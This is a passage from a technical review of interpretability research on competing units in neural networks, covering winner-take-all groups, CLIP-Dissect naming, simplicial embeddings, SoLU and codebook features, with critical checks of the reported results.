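Panousis and Chatzis add a penalty that compares the winning probabilities $p_i$ in a group of $U$ units with equal probabilities of $1/U$:

$$\sum_i p_i \log (U p_i) = \log U - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities. The penalty is zero if all the units are equally likely to win. For the three units above it is 0.38, and for a certain winner it would be $\log 3$, or about 1.10.

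The penalty applies to each picture separately, rather than to how often each unit wins over the whole dataset. Suppose unit 1 always wins for beagles, unit 2 for poodles and unit 3 for terriers, with equal numbers of pictures of each breed. The group incurs the maximum penalty on every picture, even though its units win equally often overall. It would incur no penalty if it ignored the picture and chose a winner at random. The penalty may prevent dead units by giving every unit some chance of winning, but it also discourages the specialisation the design is meant to produce.

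The label loss presumably has the opposite effect, because random winners add noise to the prediction. Müller and colleagues' auxiliary loss avoided this conflict by comparing pictures with one another. Panousis and Chatzis don't report a run without their penalty or how often each unit won, so the penalty's effect is unknown.

### The cost in accuracy

When the groups are large, only a few units are active, and the networks still classify pictures almost as well. Panousis and Chatzis tested two sizes of DeiT on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and ResNet-18 on Places365, which contains photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

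| Units per group | Units active | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Small | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | varies | 72.2% | 77.0% | 52.25% |
| 2 | 50% | 72.5% | 77.3% | 53.9% |
| 4 | 25% | – | – | 51.0% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 71.7% | – | 49.5% |
| 12 | 8.3% | – | 77.0% | – |
| 16 | 6.25% | 71.1% | 76.7% | – |
| 24 | 4.2% | 70.5% | – | – |

With 24 units per group, DeiT-Tiny lost only 1.7 percentage points of accuracy, although 23 of every 24 units in these layers output zero. ResNet-18 lost 2.75 points with groups of eight. All three networks did slightly better with groups of two than with no competition.

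The DeiT controls also differ from the competing networks in how they were trained. DeiT training normally distorts and mixes the pictures heavily. Panousis and Chatzis turned most of this off because it hurt the competing networks, but the networks with GELU got worse without it, so the figures compare each design under training that suits it. The ResNet-18 comparison is cleaner because both versions saw pictures with the same distortions. However, the competing networks still averaged four predictions, which often improves accuracy when predictions are noisy.

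### Naming a unit with CLIP-Dissect

These results show that networks can use competition without losing too much accuracy, but they don't show what the units represent. To name the units, Panousis and Chatzis used *CLIP-Dissect*, a method Oikarinen and Weng (2022) developed for ordinary networks. It relies on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions to give a matching picture and text similar lists of numbers. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any word fits any picture.

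The researcher chooses a set of pictures, which need no labels, and a list of candidate names, such as the 20,000 most common English words. CLIP scores how well each word matches each picture, and the researcher records the activation of each unit in the network under study on the same pictures. Each unit gets the name whose CLIP scores best match its activations. For example, a unit that responds most strongly to the pictures CLIP scores highest for "beagle" gets the name "beagle".

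Cosine similarity, the obvious way to compare the two lists of numbers, works badly. Oikarinen and Weng tested several rules on the output units of ResNet-50, whose correct names are the class names. On average over four sets of pictures, cosine similarity found the right name for 10.4% of the units, while their best rule, SoftWPMI, found it for 76.8%. They suggest that cosine similarity gives too much weight to pictures that barely activate the unit.

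SoftWPMI scores a name $t$ for a given unit as

$$\sum_x \log\!\big(1 + b_x\,(p(t \mid x) - 1)\big) - \log p(t).$$

Here $p(t \mid x)$ is the probability CLIP gives the name $t$ for picture $x$ when choosing from the list. The weight $b_x$ is 0.998 for the picture that activates the unit most, falls to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. A good name must therefore fit most of these hundred pictures. The last term lowers the score of names that also fit the top pictures of many other units in the layer.

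A name based on a competing unit's hundred strongest wins may not describe the rest of its wins. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 pictures, so a unit in a group of sixteen wins about 3,100 of them on average. If the hundred strongest are beagles and the other 3,000 are a mix of unrelated pictures, the unit gets the same name as one that wins only for beagles. The majority-vote scoring used for GSMax would have counted the unrelated pictures as errors.

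The method also gives every unit a name, even when the best candidate is a poor match. When Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 randomly chosen units, the names were a good match for 65.5% of them on average. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) instead treats a name as a hypothesis. It selects pictures with consistently high activation, generates possible concepts from them, and verifies those concepts in a separate step.

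### Whether competition improves the names

Panousis and Chatzis used CLIP's text encoder and another language model, mpnet, to measure how similar the hidden units' names were to ImageNet's class names. They report that the network with competing units consistently scored higher. The table lists some of their figures alongside those Oikarinen and Weng obtained for the output units of ResNet-50. All rows use SoftWPMI and the ImageNet validation images.

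| Units | Candidate names | CLIP similarity | mpnet similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, output | 20,000 words | 0.790 | 0.526 |
| ResNet-50, output | class names | 0.990 | 0.975 |
| DeiT-Tiny, hidden, no competition | 20,000 words | 0.613 | 0.176 |
| DeiT-Tiny, hidden, no competition | class names | 0.585 | 0.178 |
| DeiT-Tiny, hidden, groups of 16 | 20,000 words | 0.646 | 0.193 |
| DeiT-Tiny, hidden, groups of 16 | class names | 0.585 | 0.184 |

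The hidden units have no correct names to compare with, and Panousis and Chatzis don't explain which class name they paired with which unit. Judging by the scores, the pairing seems to have meant little. Restricting the candidates to the class names raises the CLIP similarity to 0.99 for ResNet-50's output units, because the candidates then include each unit's correct name, but lowers it for the hidden units. The hidden units' mpnet scores are also below the 0.28 that Oikarinen and Weng got with the cosine rule, which named only 16% of the output units correctly on these pictures.

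With 20,000 words, the competing units lead by 0.03 on the CLIP measure, possibly only because their names include fewer colours and more animals and objects, which are generally closer to class names. The lead is also less consistent than Panousis and Chatzis say. The competing network was ahead in all 16 comparisons with SoftWPMI, but behind in three of 16 with another naming rule, a cubed version of cosine similarity.

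They also counted how many of the 1,000 output units got exactly the right class name, using four image sets. One was Broden, the collection with labelled regions that Zhou and colleagues used.

| Pictures | DeiT-Tiny, no competition | Groups of 8 | Groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 53.1% | 50.8% |
| Broden | 68.8% | 67.4% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet | 95.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet and Broden | 95.2% | 95.7% | 95.5% |
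| Average as printed | 78.00% | 78.05% | 78.30% |
| Average of the four entries | 78.00% | 78.05% | 77.25% |

Either the printed average for groups of sixteen or one of its entries is wrong. The average would be right if one entry were 4.2 points higher. If the entries are correct, this network did worse than the one without competition. The lead for groups of eight is two more correct names out of 4,000. The discrepancy is smaller for DeiT-Small with pairs, where the printed average is 78.70% and the entries average 78.53%. The table has no DeiT-Small without competition, so its figures can't show an effect of competition either.

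This measure tests whether CLIP-Dissect can recover names that the designers had already assigned to the output units. Those units don't compete in groups, and each one learned its class from labels, so even a correct table with a clear lead would provide little evidence about groups.

### Names for a single picture

Panousis and Chatzis also show which named units were active for individual photographs. For one that seems to show a white dog, they judge the names of the ordinary network's strongest units, such as "red/orange beak & legs", to be irrelevant or contradictory. They consider the competing networks' concepts substantially more relevant. Yet the second strongest unit in the network with groups of eight is named "a cucumber plant", and the fourth strongest in the network with groups of sixteen is named "egret". A few photographs aren't enough to establish whether competition helps,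 especially when both kinds of network produce names that don't seem to fit.

A unit's name can also depend on the naming rule. For a photograph of what appears to be a sea turtle, the strongest units of a competing DeiT-Small have almost identical activations in two columns, so they are presumably the same units named by different rules.

| Activation | SoftWPMI | Rank reorder |
|---|---|---|
| 15.0 / 15.2 | sea turtle | sea turtle |
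| 11.7 | cygnet | large/webbed hind feet |
| 10.9 | large/elephant animal | dark-colored carapace |
| 9.96 | hard shell covered in spines | large/fleshy cap |
| 9.52 | sea turtle | marine ecosystem |
| 9.32 | python | tough/scaly exterior |
| 9.08 | doberman | black/tan coloration |

Some of these pairs make sense together. A unit for black and tan coats could respond strongly to Dobermans, and one for scaly skin to pythons. But only one of the seven names is the same in both columns, so someone reading the first would describe the network quite differently from someone reading the second. The rank-reorder names also seem to fit a turtle much better, although the network hasn't changed.

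### How many ordinary units are active

The main practical argument for these networks is that a researcher has fewer units to inspect. In the last hidden block of DeiT-Tiny, groups of sixteen leave 48 of the 768 units active for each picture. In the ordinary network, about 98% are active, according to Panousis and Chatzis.

That percentage depends on counting any output other than zero as active. GELU multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is below that input, so almost no input gives exactly zero. An input of 2 gives 1.95, an input of −3 gives −0.004, and the lowest possible output is −0.17, for an input of about −0.75. For the photograph of the white dog, the weakest units listed for the ordinary network all have this minimum output and still count as active.

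For this picture at least, the ordinary network had fewer strongly active units than the network with groups of sixteen. Its seven listed outputs run from 3.06 down to 0.71. If these are the seven largest, as the description implies, the other 761 units all output 0.71 or less, under a quarter of the maximum. In the network with groups of sixteen, the seventh strongest output is still about half the maximum. A researcher could get a short list of units from the ordinary network by setting a threshold, although many small outputs may still add up to a large effect on the prediction. A fair comparison would turn off the weaker units in both networks and measure how far accuracy falls.

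### Whether the units of a group belong together

Panousis and Chatzis didn't test whether the units in a group represent variations of one concept. They name each unit separately and leave descriptions of whole groups to future work. But their examples give some evidence about how concepts are spread across groups. In the network with groups of sixteen, three of the active units for the photograph of a white dog are named "large/fluffy white dog". Only one unit per group can be active, so these three belong to different groups. "Sea turtle" also appears in two groups for the other photograph. The names may be too coarse to show a real difference between these units, or the groups may have found the same division, as Mozer warned that independent groups tend to do.

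The missing test would take little work because the network and the names already exist. A layer of 48 groups with sixteen units each contains 5,760 pairs of units that share a group. The researcher would compare the average similarity of the names in those pairs with the average after randomly reassigning units to groups. If groups represent concepts, names should be more alike within the real groups. There is little reason to expect this, because the units have separate outgoing weights and the groups have no labels. Names within the real groups might even be less alike than names within random ones.

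*Transformers with Stochastic Competition for Tabular Data Modelling* (2024) applies the same random groups to tabular data and presents them mainly as protection against overfitting. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) assigns each group to a class, as GSMax did, and keeps only the few outputs with the largest absolute values in each group. As with the 2013 pairs, its layers have no other activation function.

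*ConwayNet* (2026) studies a form of inhibition between units inspired by the Game of Life, and measures which pixels the prediction is most sensitive to. In convolutional networks with this inhibition, sensitivity per pixel was 4 to 14 times higher on the object than off it. Further checks showed that the maps for networks with fully connected layers, which also seemed to highlight the object, reflected a sensitivity built into the inhibition rather than what those networks relied on.

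## Group softmax with no labels at all

The networks with GSMax, subclass distillation and winner-take-all blocks learned from class labels, even where the labels were broad. Self-supervised training uses no labels. It makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping it in two places and changing the colours, and adjusts the network so that both copies get matching representations. The network could achieve this by giving every picture the same output. The BYOL method prevents this in practice by adding a second network, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the first one's. The first network has to predict the second one's output for the other copy.

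Nothing in this procedure refers to dogs or breeds, although the choice of alterations affects which differences between pictures the network learns to ignore. The network trains without labels, so if its competing units match known classes, the match can't come from labels.

### Thousands of small groups

Lavoie, Tsirigotis and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicial Embeddings in Self-Supervised Learning and Downstream Classification*, added a group softmax to seven self-supervised methods. The encoder, the main part of the network, turns a picture into a list of numbers (512 in a ResNet-18). A linear layer turns this list into $L$ groups of $V$ units, and each group applies an ordinary softmax with temperature $T$. The layers that compare the two copies then receive all $L \times V$ outputs. The embeddings are called simplicial because $V$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1 are a point on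 a simplex, which for three units is a triangle.

Lavoie and colleagues usually used 5,000 groups of 13 units, or 65,000 outputs. Accuracy rose steeply with group size up to about 13 units and then levelled off, while adding more groups kept improving it. They therefore chose the group size for accuracy, and it has no known connection to the number of variations in any concept. All 5,000 groups receive the same 512 numbers and initially differ only in their random weights. The groups also have no rest state in which all their units are off.

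### How temperature sets the entropy

The entropy of a group with outputs $p_j$ is $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$. It is 0 for a single winner and $\ln 13$, or about 2.56, for thirteen equal outputs. (With natural logarithms the unit is not the bit.)

A normalisation step before the softmax gives the units' activations a common spread, which makes the temperature easier to interpret than in most networks. Thirteen activations drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 typically run from about −1.67 to 1.67, and the largest leads the next by about 0.5. For these values the softmax gives:

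| Temperature | Largest output | Entropy | Sensitivity of the largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 | practically 0 |

The largest output, $p$, changes with its own activation at a rate of $p(1-p)/T$. When the temperature $T$ is 0.01, this sensitivity is so small that almost no training signal gets through the group. Lavoie and colleagues give this as the reason not to set the temperature too low, and say that a high temperature makes the competition too weak to be useful.

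They trained BYOL at several temperatures and plotted the entropy of every group for every training picture. At a temperature of 0.01, most groups nearly had a single winner, while at high temperatures they were close to uniform. At 0.01 and 0.1, the plots also had a peak at $\ln 2$, or 0.69, because many groups had two units with outputs of about 0.5 each.

Lavoie and colleagues don't explain these ties, but part of the peak comes from how entropy is calculated. When only two units have a noticeable output, the entropy can't exceed $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), and it hardly falls as the split becomes slightly uneven. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 still give 0.67, so many near-ties appear at almost the same place on the plot.

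That can't be the whole explanation if the ties are common at 0.01. At that temperature, two outputs stay between 0.4 and 0.6 only if the activations differ by less than 0.004, and thirteen independent units would produce such a close tie less than 1% of the time. Perhaps the two units have learned nearly the same weights. When two different units almost tie, a slight change in the crop can switch the winner, so the two copies of the picture get different outputs. Two units with the same weights rise and fall together, so each outputs 0.5 for both copies. Comparing the weights of tied units would test this guess. If it is right, a researcher who named units by their wins would split one feature arbitrarily between two names.

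Competition was weak in many of the networks behind the main results. The temperatures that Lavoie and colleagues selected for CIFAR-100 ranged from 0.04 for the method MoCo to 1.0 for BYOL and three other methods. At 1.0, the largest output in a typical group starts at only about 0.27, although training may raise it.

### Accuracy with and without the groups

Lavoie and colleagues measured the quality of a representation by freezing the trained network and training a linear classifier on its outputs, using the labels of all 100 CIFAR-100 classes. The figures are averages over five runs.

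| Self-supervised method | Without groups | With groups | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 65.8% | 69.5% | 3.7 |
| MoCo | 69.3% | 71.0% | 1.7 |
| BYOL | 70.7% | 73.9% | 3.2 |
| Barlow Twins | 70.7% | 73.0% | 2.3 |
| SwAV | 64.6% | 67.7% | 3.1 |
| DINO | 66.8% | 69.2% | 2.4 |
| VICReg | 68.5% | 71.4% | 2.9 |

The standard deviations are between 0.2 and 0.4 points, so these gains of roughly 2 to 4 points aren't noise. But the classifier had 65,000 inputs with the groups and 512 without them, and a wider input could have helped by itself.

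A control experiment with BYOL and a larger encoder, ResNet-50, shows that the wide layer alone does not explain the improvement. The network with groups reached 77.3%. When Lavoie and colleagues kept the wide layer but removed the softmax, the classifier scored 69.8% on the wide layer and 74.2% on the encoder below it. Applying a softmax to that wide layer only after training raised its score to 72.3%. The improvement therefore depends on training with the softmax in place.

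The result also depends on details that have little to do with competition. With ResNet-18, dividing the encoder's 512 numbers directly into groups gave 63.0%, well below plain BYOL. Using a hidden layer before the groups instead of a single linear layer gave 65.0%, and leaving out the normalisation step gave 57.9% with the usual training settings.

### Hard winners during training and afterwards

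Lavoie and colleagues also trained BYOL with two forms of hard competition. In one, each of the 5,000 groups sampled a single winner by Gumbel-softmax, as in DISCOVER, and output 1 for the winner and 0 for the rest. In the other, vector quantization, each of 512 groups output the closest of 128 stored lists of numbers.

| Network | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|
| BYOL | 70.7% |
| with Gumbel one-hot groups | 48.6% |
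| with vector quantization | 65.6% |
| with soft groups, only the winner kept after training | 73.2% |
| with soft groups | 73.9% |

The difference must come from training, not from reducing each group to its winner, because the network with 73.2% also gave the classifier only the winners. With a softmax, the training procedure can calculate exactly how each weight affects the loss. Both hard methods instead rely on straight-through estimates, like those in DISCOVER, and Lavoie and colleagues describe such estimates as biased or highly variable.

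Self-supervised training probably makes this worse, because it trains the network to give matching outputs for two copies of a picture. Suppose both copies give a group the probabilities 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04 from the earlier example. If the group draws a winner separately for each copy, the two winners agree only 57% of the time, even though the activations are identical. Training then penalises the network for random noise. Vector quantization has no random draw, which may be why it lost much less accuracy, although its groups also differed in number and size. Even without randomness, a tiny difference between the copies can change the winner when two units are close, whereas it would change the outputs of a soft group only slightly.

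Keeping only the winners after training lowered the score by only 0.7 points. One reason is that the classifier was probably already receiving little besides the winners. BYOL training used a temperature of 1.0, but the classifier that scored 73.9% received outputs recalculated at 0.1. For the thirteen typical activations above, that change raises the largest output from 0.27 to 0.99.

Having many groups also helps. Each winner indicates which of thirteen regions the encoder's output falls in, and 5,000 overlapping divisions into regions can locate it fairly precisely. Lavoie and colleagues found that networks with more groups were less harmed by low temperatures in the classifier, and suggest that the information is spread across groups. This is good for accuracy but discouraging for anyone who wants to interpret the units, because no single group has to represent anything recognisable if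 the classifier can identify a class by combining thousands of them.

They also prove an upper limit on the classifier's error on new pictures. One term shrinks as the temperature falls, because pictures with the same winners then give the classifier nearly identical inputs, so it can't fit accidental differences between them. Another term is the same with and without the softmax, and in their proof it grows with the square root of the number of possible combinations of winners. With 5,000 groups of 13 there are $13^{5000}$ combinations, so the limit is far above 100% and can't explain the size of the measured gains.

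### The coherence measure

Classification accuracy depends on all the units together. To find out whether single units match the classes in a meaningful way, Lavoie and colleagues looked at which units the linear classifier relied on. Their coherence measure works as follows:

1. For each class, keep the $K$ units with the largest weights in the classifier.
2. Drop any unit that only one class has kept.
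3. Link two classes if they share a remaining unit.
4. For each class, calculate the share of its linked classes that belong to the same super-class.
5. Average these shares over all the classes.

Here is an invented classifier with five units and four classes, two kinds of aquatic mammal and two kinds of flower. With $K = 2$, each class keeps the two weights in bold.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
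|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | **0.9** | 0.1 | 0.2 | **0.7** | 0.0 |
| Whale | **0.8** | 0.2 | **0.6** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rose | 0.0 | **0.9** | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.2 |
| Tulip | 0.1 | **0.7** | 0.2 | 0.1 | **0.5** |

Units 3 and 5 don't count because each serves only one class. Unit 1 links beaver with whale, unit 2 links rose with tulip, and unit 4 links beaver with rose. Beaver and rose each have two links, one of them within their own super-class, so their shares are 1/2. Whale and tulip each have one link, within their own super-class, so their shares are 1. The coherence is the average share, (1/2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 4 = 0.75.

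In CIFAR-100, each class is related to four of the other 99, so random links would give a coherence of about 4%. With $K = 5$, Lavoie and colleagues found that the soft groups produced small clusters of related classes, such as flowers or aquatic mammals. Plain BYOL instead linked many classes into one jumbled cluster.

They compared the group softmax with plain BYOL, with BYOL plus an equally wide layer without the softmax, and with BYOL after independent component analysis (ICA), which remixes the outputs to make them as statistically independent as possible. They plot the scores as curves for different values of $K$ and conclude that the softmax leads to features that match the semantic categories in the data. The wide layer is the most useful control because unrelated classes are much less likely to share a unit by accident when there are 65,000 to choose from.

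The outputs of the wide layer and of ICA can be negative, though, so a single unit can be evidence for tulips when it is positive and for tractors when it is negative. Lavoie and colleagues describe the selected features as those with the highest magnitude, which would link tulips with tractors through this unit. Softmax outputs are never negative, so such accidental links should be rarer with them, whether or not the units compete. Plain BYOL's outputs are never negative either, but it has only 512. Replacing the softmax with a logistic function on each of the 65,000 units would remove the competition while keeping the outputs positive.

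### Units that the measure ignores

The network learned without labels, but its coherence score requires a classifier that learned from all 100 classes. With $K = 5$, the classifier selects at most 500 of the 65,000 units, or less than 1%. The score could therefore be high even if nearly all the other units were meaningless.

The measure also favors the wrong units for this purpose. A unit that responded equally to beavers and whales would raise the score, even though it would represent aquatic mammals in general. A unit that responded only to beavers would drop out in the second step. If every class had its own units, shared with no other class, as a group of variations should provide, the measure would have no links left to average.

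The coherence calculation doesn't use the groups. In the invented example, the five units could belong to one group or to five, and the coherence would still be 0.75. Coherence therefore can't show whether the members of a group are variations of one concept, and Lavoie and colleagues didn't test this separately. A researcher could check whether the classes that a group's thirteen units respond to come from the same super-class more often than the classes for thirteen units picked from different groups.

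There is reason to doubt that they would. Every group has a winner for every picture, so a group can represent kinds of flower only if at least one of its units covers everything that isn't a flower. Neither the training goal nor the softmax favours that arrangement over one where its thirteen units divide up all the pictures.

### Codes made from the winners

The most direct comparison of such groups with known variations is in *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023). They used computer-generated pictures of simple objects, in which the colours of the floor, wall and object and the object's size were known. Their network did have labels, since it learned to predict a number calculated from these four factors. Adding a group softmax alone gave no improvement over an ordinary network on combinations of values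 missing from the training set.

The groups helped only when combined with iterated learning, in which a fresh network repeatedly learns to copy the old one's groups and then continues with the task. Ren and colleagues took pairs of pictures and measured how closely the number of groups whose winners differed followed the number of factors whose values differed. With the softmax alone, this correlation stopped rising after about 200 passes through the data and then slowly fell, but with iterated learning it kept rising. Even a high correlation wouldn't prove that each factor has its own group, because the correlation depends only on how many groups change winners.

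Ren and colleagues also explain why a code that gives each factor its own group is unlikely to appear by chance. Two factors with three values each have nine combinations, and two groups of three units have nine pairs of winners. There are 362,880 ways to match the combinations to the pairs one to one, but by their count, only 72 of them produce such a code.

Lavoie, Noukhovitch and Courville used the winners to control an image generator in *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* (2025). They added 512 groups of 256 units to DINOv2, a large self-supervised model, trained it further on ImageNet, and recorded only which unit won in each group. A linear classifier scored 84.8% on ImageNet with these codes and 85.9% with DINOv2's ordinary output. They also mixed the codes of two pictures by taking each group's winner at random from one or the other.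 The generator produced varied pictures of dogs with fur like pasta when given mixed codes from a komondor (a dog with a corded white coat) and a plate of carbonara.

They take such blends as evidence that the codes are compositional, but the blends don't require single winners to have meanings. The generator's input is the average of 512 learned lists of numbers, one for each winner. A random mixture of two codes therefore produces an input near the midpoint between those for the two pictures, with some variation from one mixture to the next, which could be enough to produce varied blends. Changing one winner at a time and looking for a consistent change in the picture would be a better test of what that winner represents.

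In *Simplicial Embeddings Improve Sample Efficiency in Actor-Critic Agents*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2025) added soft groups to reinforcement learning programs, which learned from rewards to control simulated robots. The programs learned faster, and their groups moved closer to a single winner during training. Soft groups again did better than Gumbel one-hot groups and vector quantization, so the CIFAR-100 result wasn't limited to pictures or to BYOL. With 64 groups, the number of units in each hardly affected the reward, which suggests that the group size didn't need to match any number of variations in the task. The researchers mainly measured rewards and the stability of learning, and didn't try to name the units.

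*Lngram v2* (Zheng, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests single units more carefully, using a different design. It adds a memory to a model that processes pictures and text. In each of two layers, 128 groups turn the model's internal state into codes. Each group makes four yes-or-no decisions, which together select one of 16 codes. Only one code in each group is therefore active at a time, although there is no softmax and the codes don't compete. Zheng and colleagues looked for links between codes and concepts in 7,000 photographs and checked them on 3,000 others. Of the 14,002 links they could check, 66% held up.

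Most of these codes are far from being detectors, even in the examples chosen as illustrations. One code raises the probability of a giraffe from 2.4% to 21.7%, so there is still no giraffe in nearly four out of five cases. Zheng and colleagues also compared predictions from all 128 groups with those from the single most informative group for each concept and picture. The predictions from all the groups scored 2 to 12 times as high, so most of the information about a concept was in combinations of codes.

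## Competition built into language models

The codes in Lngram v2 belonged to a memory attached to a model. Two earlier projects, from 2022 and 2023, built the competition into a language model's main computation.

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Most language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and a feedforward block of units, which processes each token separately.

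### One softmax over a whole layer

At the AI company Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function of the feedforward block with one they called SoLU. It multiplies each unit's activation by that unit's softmax output:

$$\text{SoLU}(a)_i = a_i\,\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}.$$

The sum runs over every unit in the block, so the whole layer is one group.

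If four units have activations (4, 0, 0, 0), raising $e$ to each activation gives 54.6, 1, 1 and 1. The first unit's softmax output is therefore 54.6 / 57.6, or 0.95, and multiplying each activation by its softmax output gives (3.79, 0, 0, 0). The activations (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same Euclidean length, but each unit's softmax output is 1/4, so the result is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The first pattern keeps 95% of its length and the second only 25%. A feature that has its own unit passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over many units shrinks, which creates an incentive during training to put important features on single units.

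Several units can still be active together. For example, activations of (4, 1, 4, 1) become about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). A language model needs this because one word can be German, part of a recipe and in a heading at once.

The size of the group strongly affects how much an activation shrinks. In a group of 4,096 units with all the others at zero, an activation of 4 would shrink to 0.05, and a unit would need an activation of about 8.3 to keep half of it. The larger models ran on several processors and applied a separate softmax to each processor's share of the units, so they did have groups, but the hardware determined which units belonged to each. In informal experiments, Elhage and colleagues noticed no substantial effect of this division on performance or interpretability.

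### The normalisation that removed the cost

With SoLU alone, a model predicted text only as well as an ordinary model 30–50% smaller, and the loss in performance was greater in larger models. Adding layer normalisation after SoLU removed this loss, and the models then performed like ordinary ones between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the block's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Leaving out its learned scaling, it has this effect on two patterns:

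| Activations | After SoLU | Length | After normalisation | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37, 0, 0 | 0.52 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 2 |

SoLU makes the second pattern faint, and the normalisation restores it to the same strength as the first. The softmax's denominator does not affect the final result, because it divides all the outputs by the same number and the normalisation undoes that division. The next layer would receive the same values if each unit computed $a e^a$ by itself before the normalisation.

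The exponential still makes strong units dominate weak ones for the same token. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspected that their models had two tiers of features. Features with their own units would dominate whenever one was present, and features spread over many units would come through when no such dominant feature was present.

### A blind rating of 660 units

Three of the researchers rated units without knowing which model each came from. The units came from models of five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), with 60 from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model at each size. For each unit, the rater spent one or two minutes on about 20 passages that activated it strongly. A unit counted as interpretable if one rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations.

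In models of up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable units rose from about 35% to about 60%. With about 240 units of each kind, this increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 64 layers, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five units out of 60, which could easily be due to chance.

The remaining 60 units came from a 16-layer control with the extra normalisation but no SoLU. It scored about halfway between the other two models, so normalisation alone may account for about half the gain. The control and SoLU models differed by roughly 12 points, which is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the ratings show that the two changes together made units easier to read but not that the softmax contributed.

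The raters also looked at activations before normalisation, but the next layer receives them after it. To check whether this mattered, one researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body. After normalisation, many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words. This was an informal check of one unit, and the researcher knew which set each passage came from, but the result fits the suspicion that faint, spread-out features were reaching the next layer.

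Someone who studied only the activations before normalisation could therefore think they understood the layer while missing much of what it passes on. Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because they could interpret features that they could not before. But they later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about the rating method. A unit's strongest activations are a poor guide to its weaker ones, especially when the design favours clear strong activations.

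Some of the readable units looked like variations of one concept. One responded to the word "die" in German, another in Dutch and a third in Afrikaans, and none responded to the English word. A unit for hexadecimal text in a small model seemed to split into units for particular hexadecimal characters in a larger model. But the researchers had to find these related units by hand, because a single softmax over the layer doesn't indicate which units belong together.

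SoLU models remained uncommon, according to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the hidden features suggest that constraining one part of a network may not remove the incentive for superposition. The paper gives this as a reason to try constraining the whole network, such as by making most of its weights zero.

### One code per attention head

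Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, used a stricter form of competition. They placed codebooks at certain points in the network, each usually containing 10,000 codes, which are learned lists of numbers. The network finds the $k$ codes closest in direction to its current activations and passes on their sum in place of those activations. A code is either off or contributes the same numbers every time, so it cannot be faintly active.

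With $k = 1$, each codebook is a winner-take-all group whose units are its codes. Each attention head has its own codebook, so a layer with four heads has four groups with one winner each. With $k = 8$, the eight best codes in each group are active together.

The codes carry little information. One code chosen from 10,000 carries at most 14 bits and eight carry at most 91, compared with 16,384 bits for a list of 1,024 ordinary 16-bit activations. The researchers started from trained models and continued training with the codebooks in place. Each token updated only the codes chosen for it, and most codes fell out of use. In one model, between 11 and 3,071 of the 10,000 codes in each codebook were ever active on test data. Starting with fewer codes nevertheless made the model less accurate.

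### A test with known states

To compare codes with a known ground truth, Tamkin and colleagues designed a machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. From each state, the machine moves at random to one of ten permitted next states. A four-layer transformer learned to predict its moves from a string of digits, without being given the list of permitted moves.

Without codebooks, the network made permitted moves 96.8% of the time, compared with 10% for random moves. With one code per attention head, the figure was 96.4%. Adding a codebook after each feedforward block, also with one winner, lowered it to 63.7%. The researchers analysed this last network, so the codes they describe come from a model that made forbidden moves more than a third of the time.

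Some codes after the feedforward blocks each responded almost only to one state. Their precision, the share of their activations that fell on the right state, averaged 97.1%. The best ordinary unit for each state averaged 70.5%, with its threshold set to catch the same share of cases. A layer has only 128 units for 100 states and 686 combinations of a state with a following digit, so these can't all have their own unit. The comparison favours the codes, though, because the researchers had picked ones that reliably matched states from 10,000 candidates in each codebook.

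In higher layers, more of the codes each represented several states. States that shared a code tended to have similar successors, so the codes in these layers seem to reflect what the network is about to predict.

Several attention heads had a code that covered all states beginning with a particular digit, such as 51, 52 and 53. A head with one such code for each digit would be a group for "first digit" with ten variations, which is what competition within groups is supposed to produce. Tamkin and colleagues don't report whether any head had all ten codes.

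### Switching a code on

Calling a code "state 40" means only that the code and the state occur together. Later layers might get the state from somewhere else instead, and the name would still look right. Names from majority votes and CLIP-Dissect are also evidence only that a unit and a concept occur together.

Tamkin and colleagues therefore replaced active codes with codes for another state and let the network finish its computation. If the codes were named correctly, the network should then predict that state's successors. Across 500 random swaps, its predictions moved most of the way toward those for the other state when the researchers changed the codes after all the relevant feedforward blocks. With codes for a state plus a digit, the predictions became almost identical to those for the other state. Changing the codes after only one block, or only those in the attention heads, had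 much less effect.

This test is stronger evidence than a name because the researchers activated the code themselves instead of relying on the text to activate it. A code that merely accompanies a state would have failed. The test also showed that the information was spread over several layers, which the names alone could not show.

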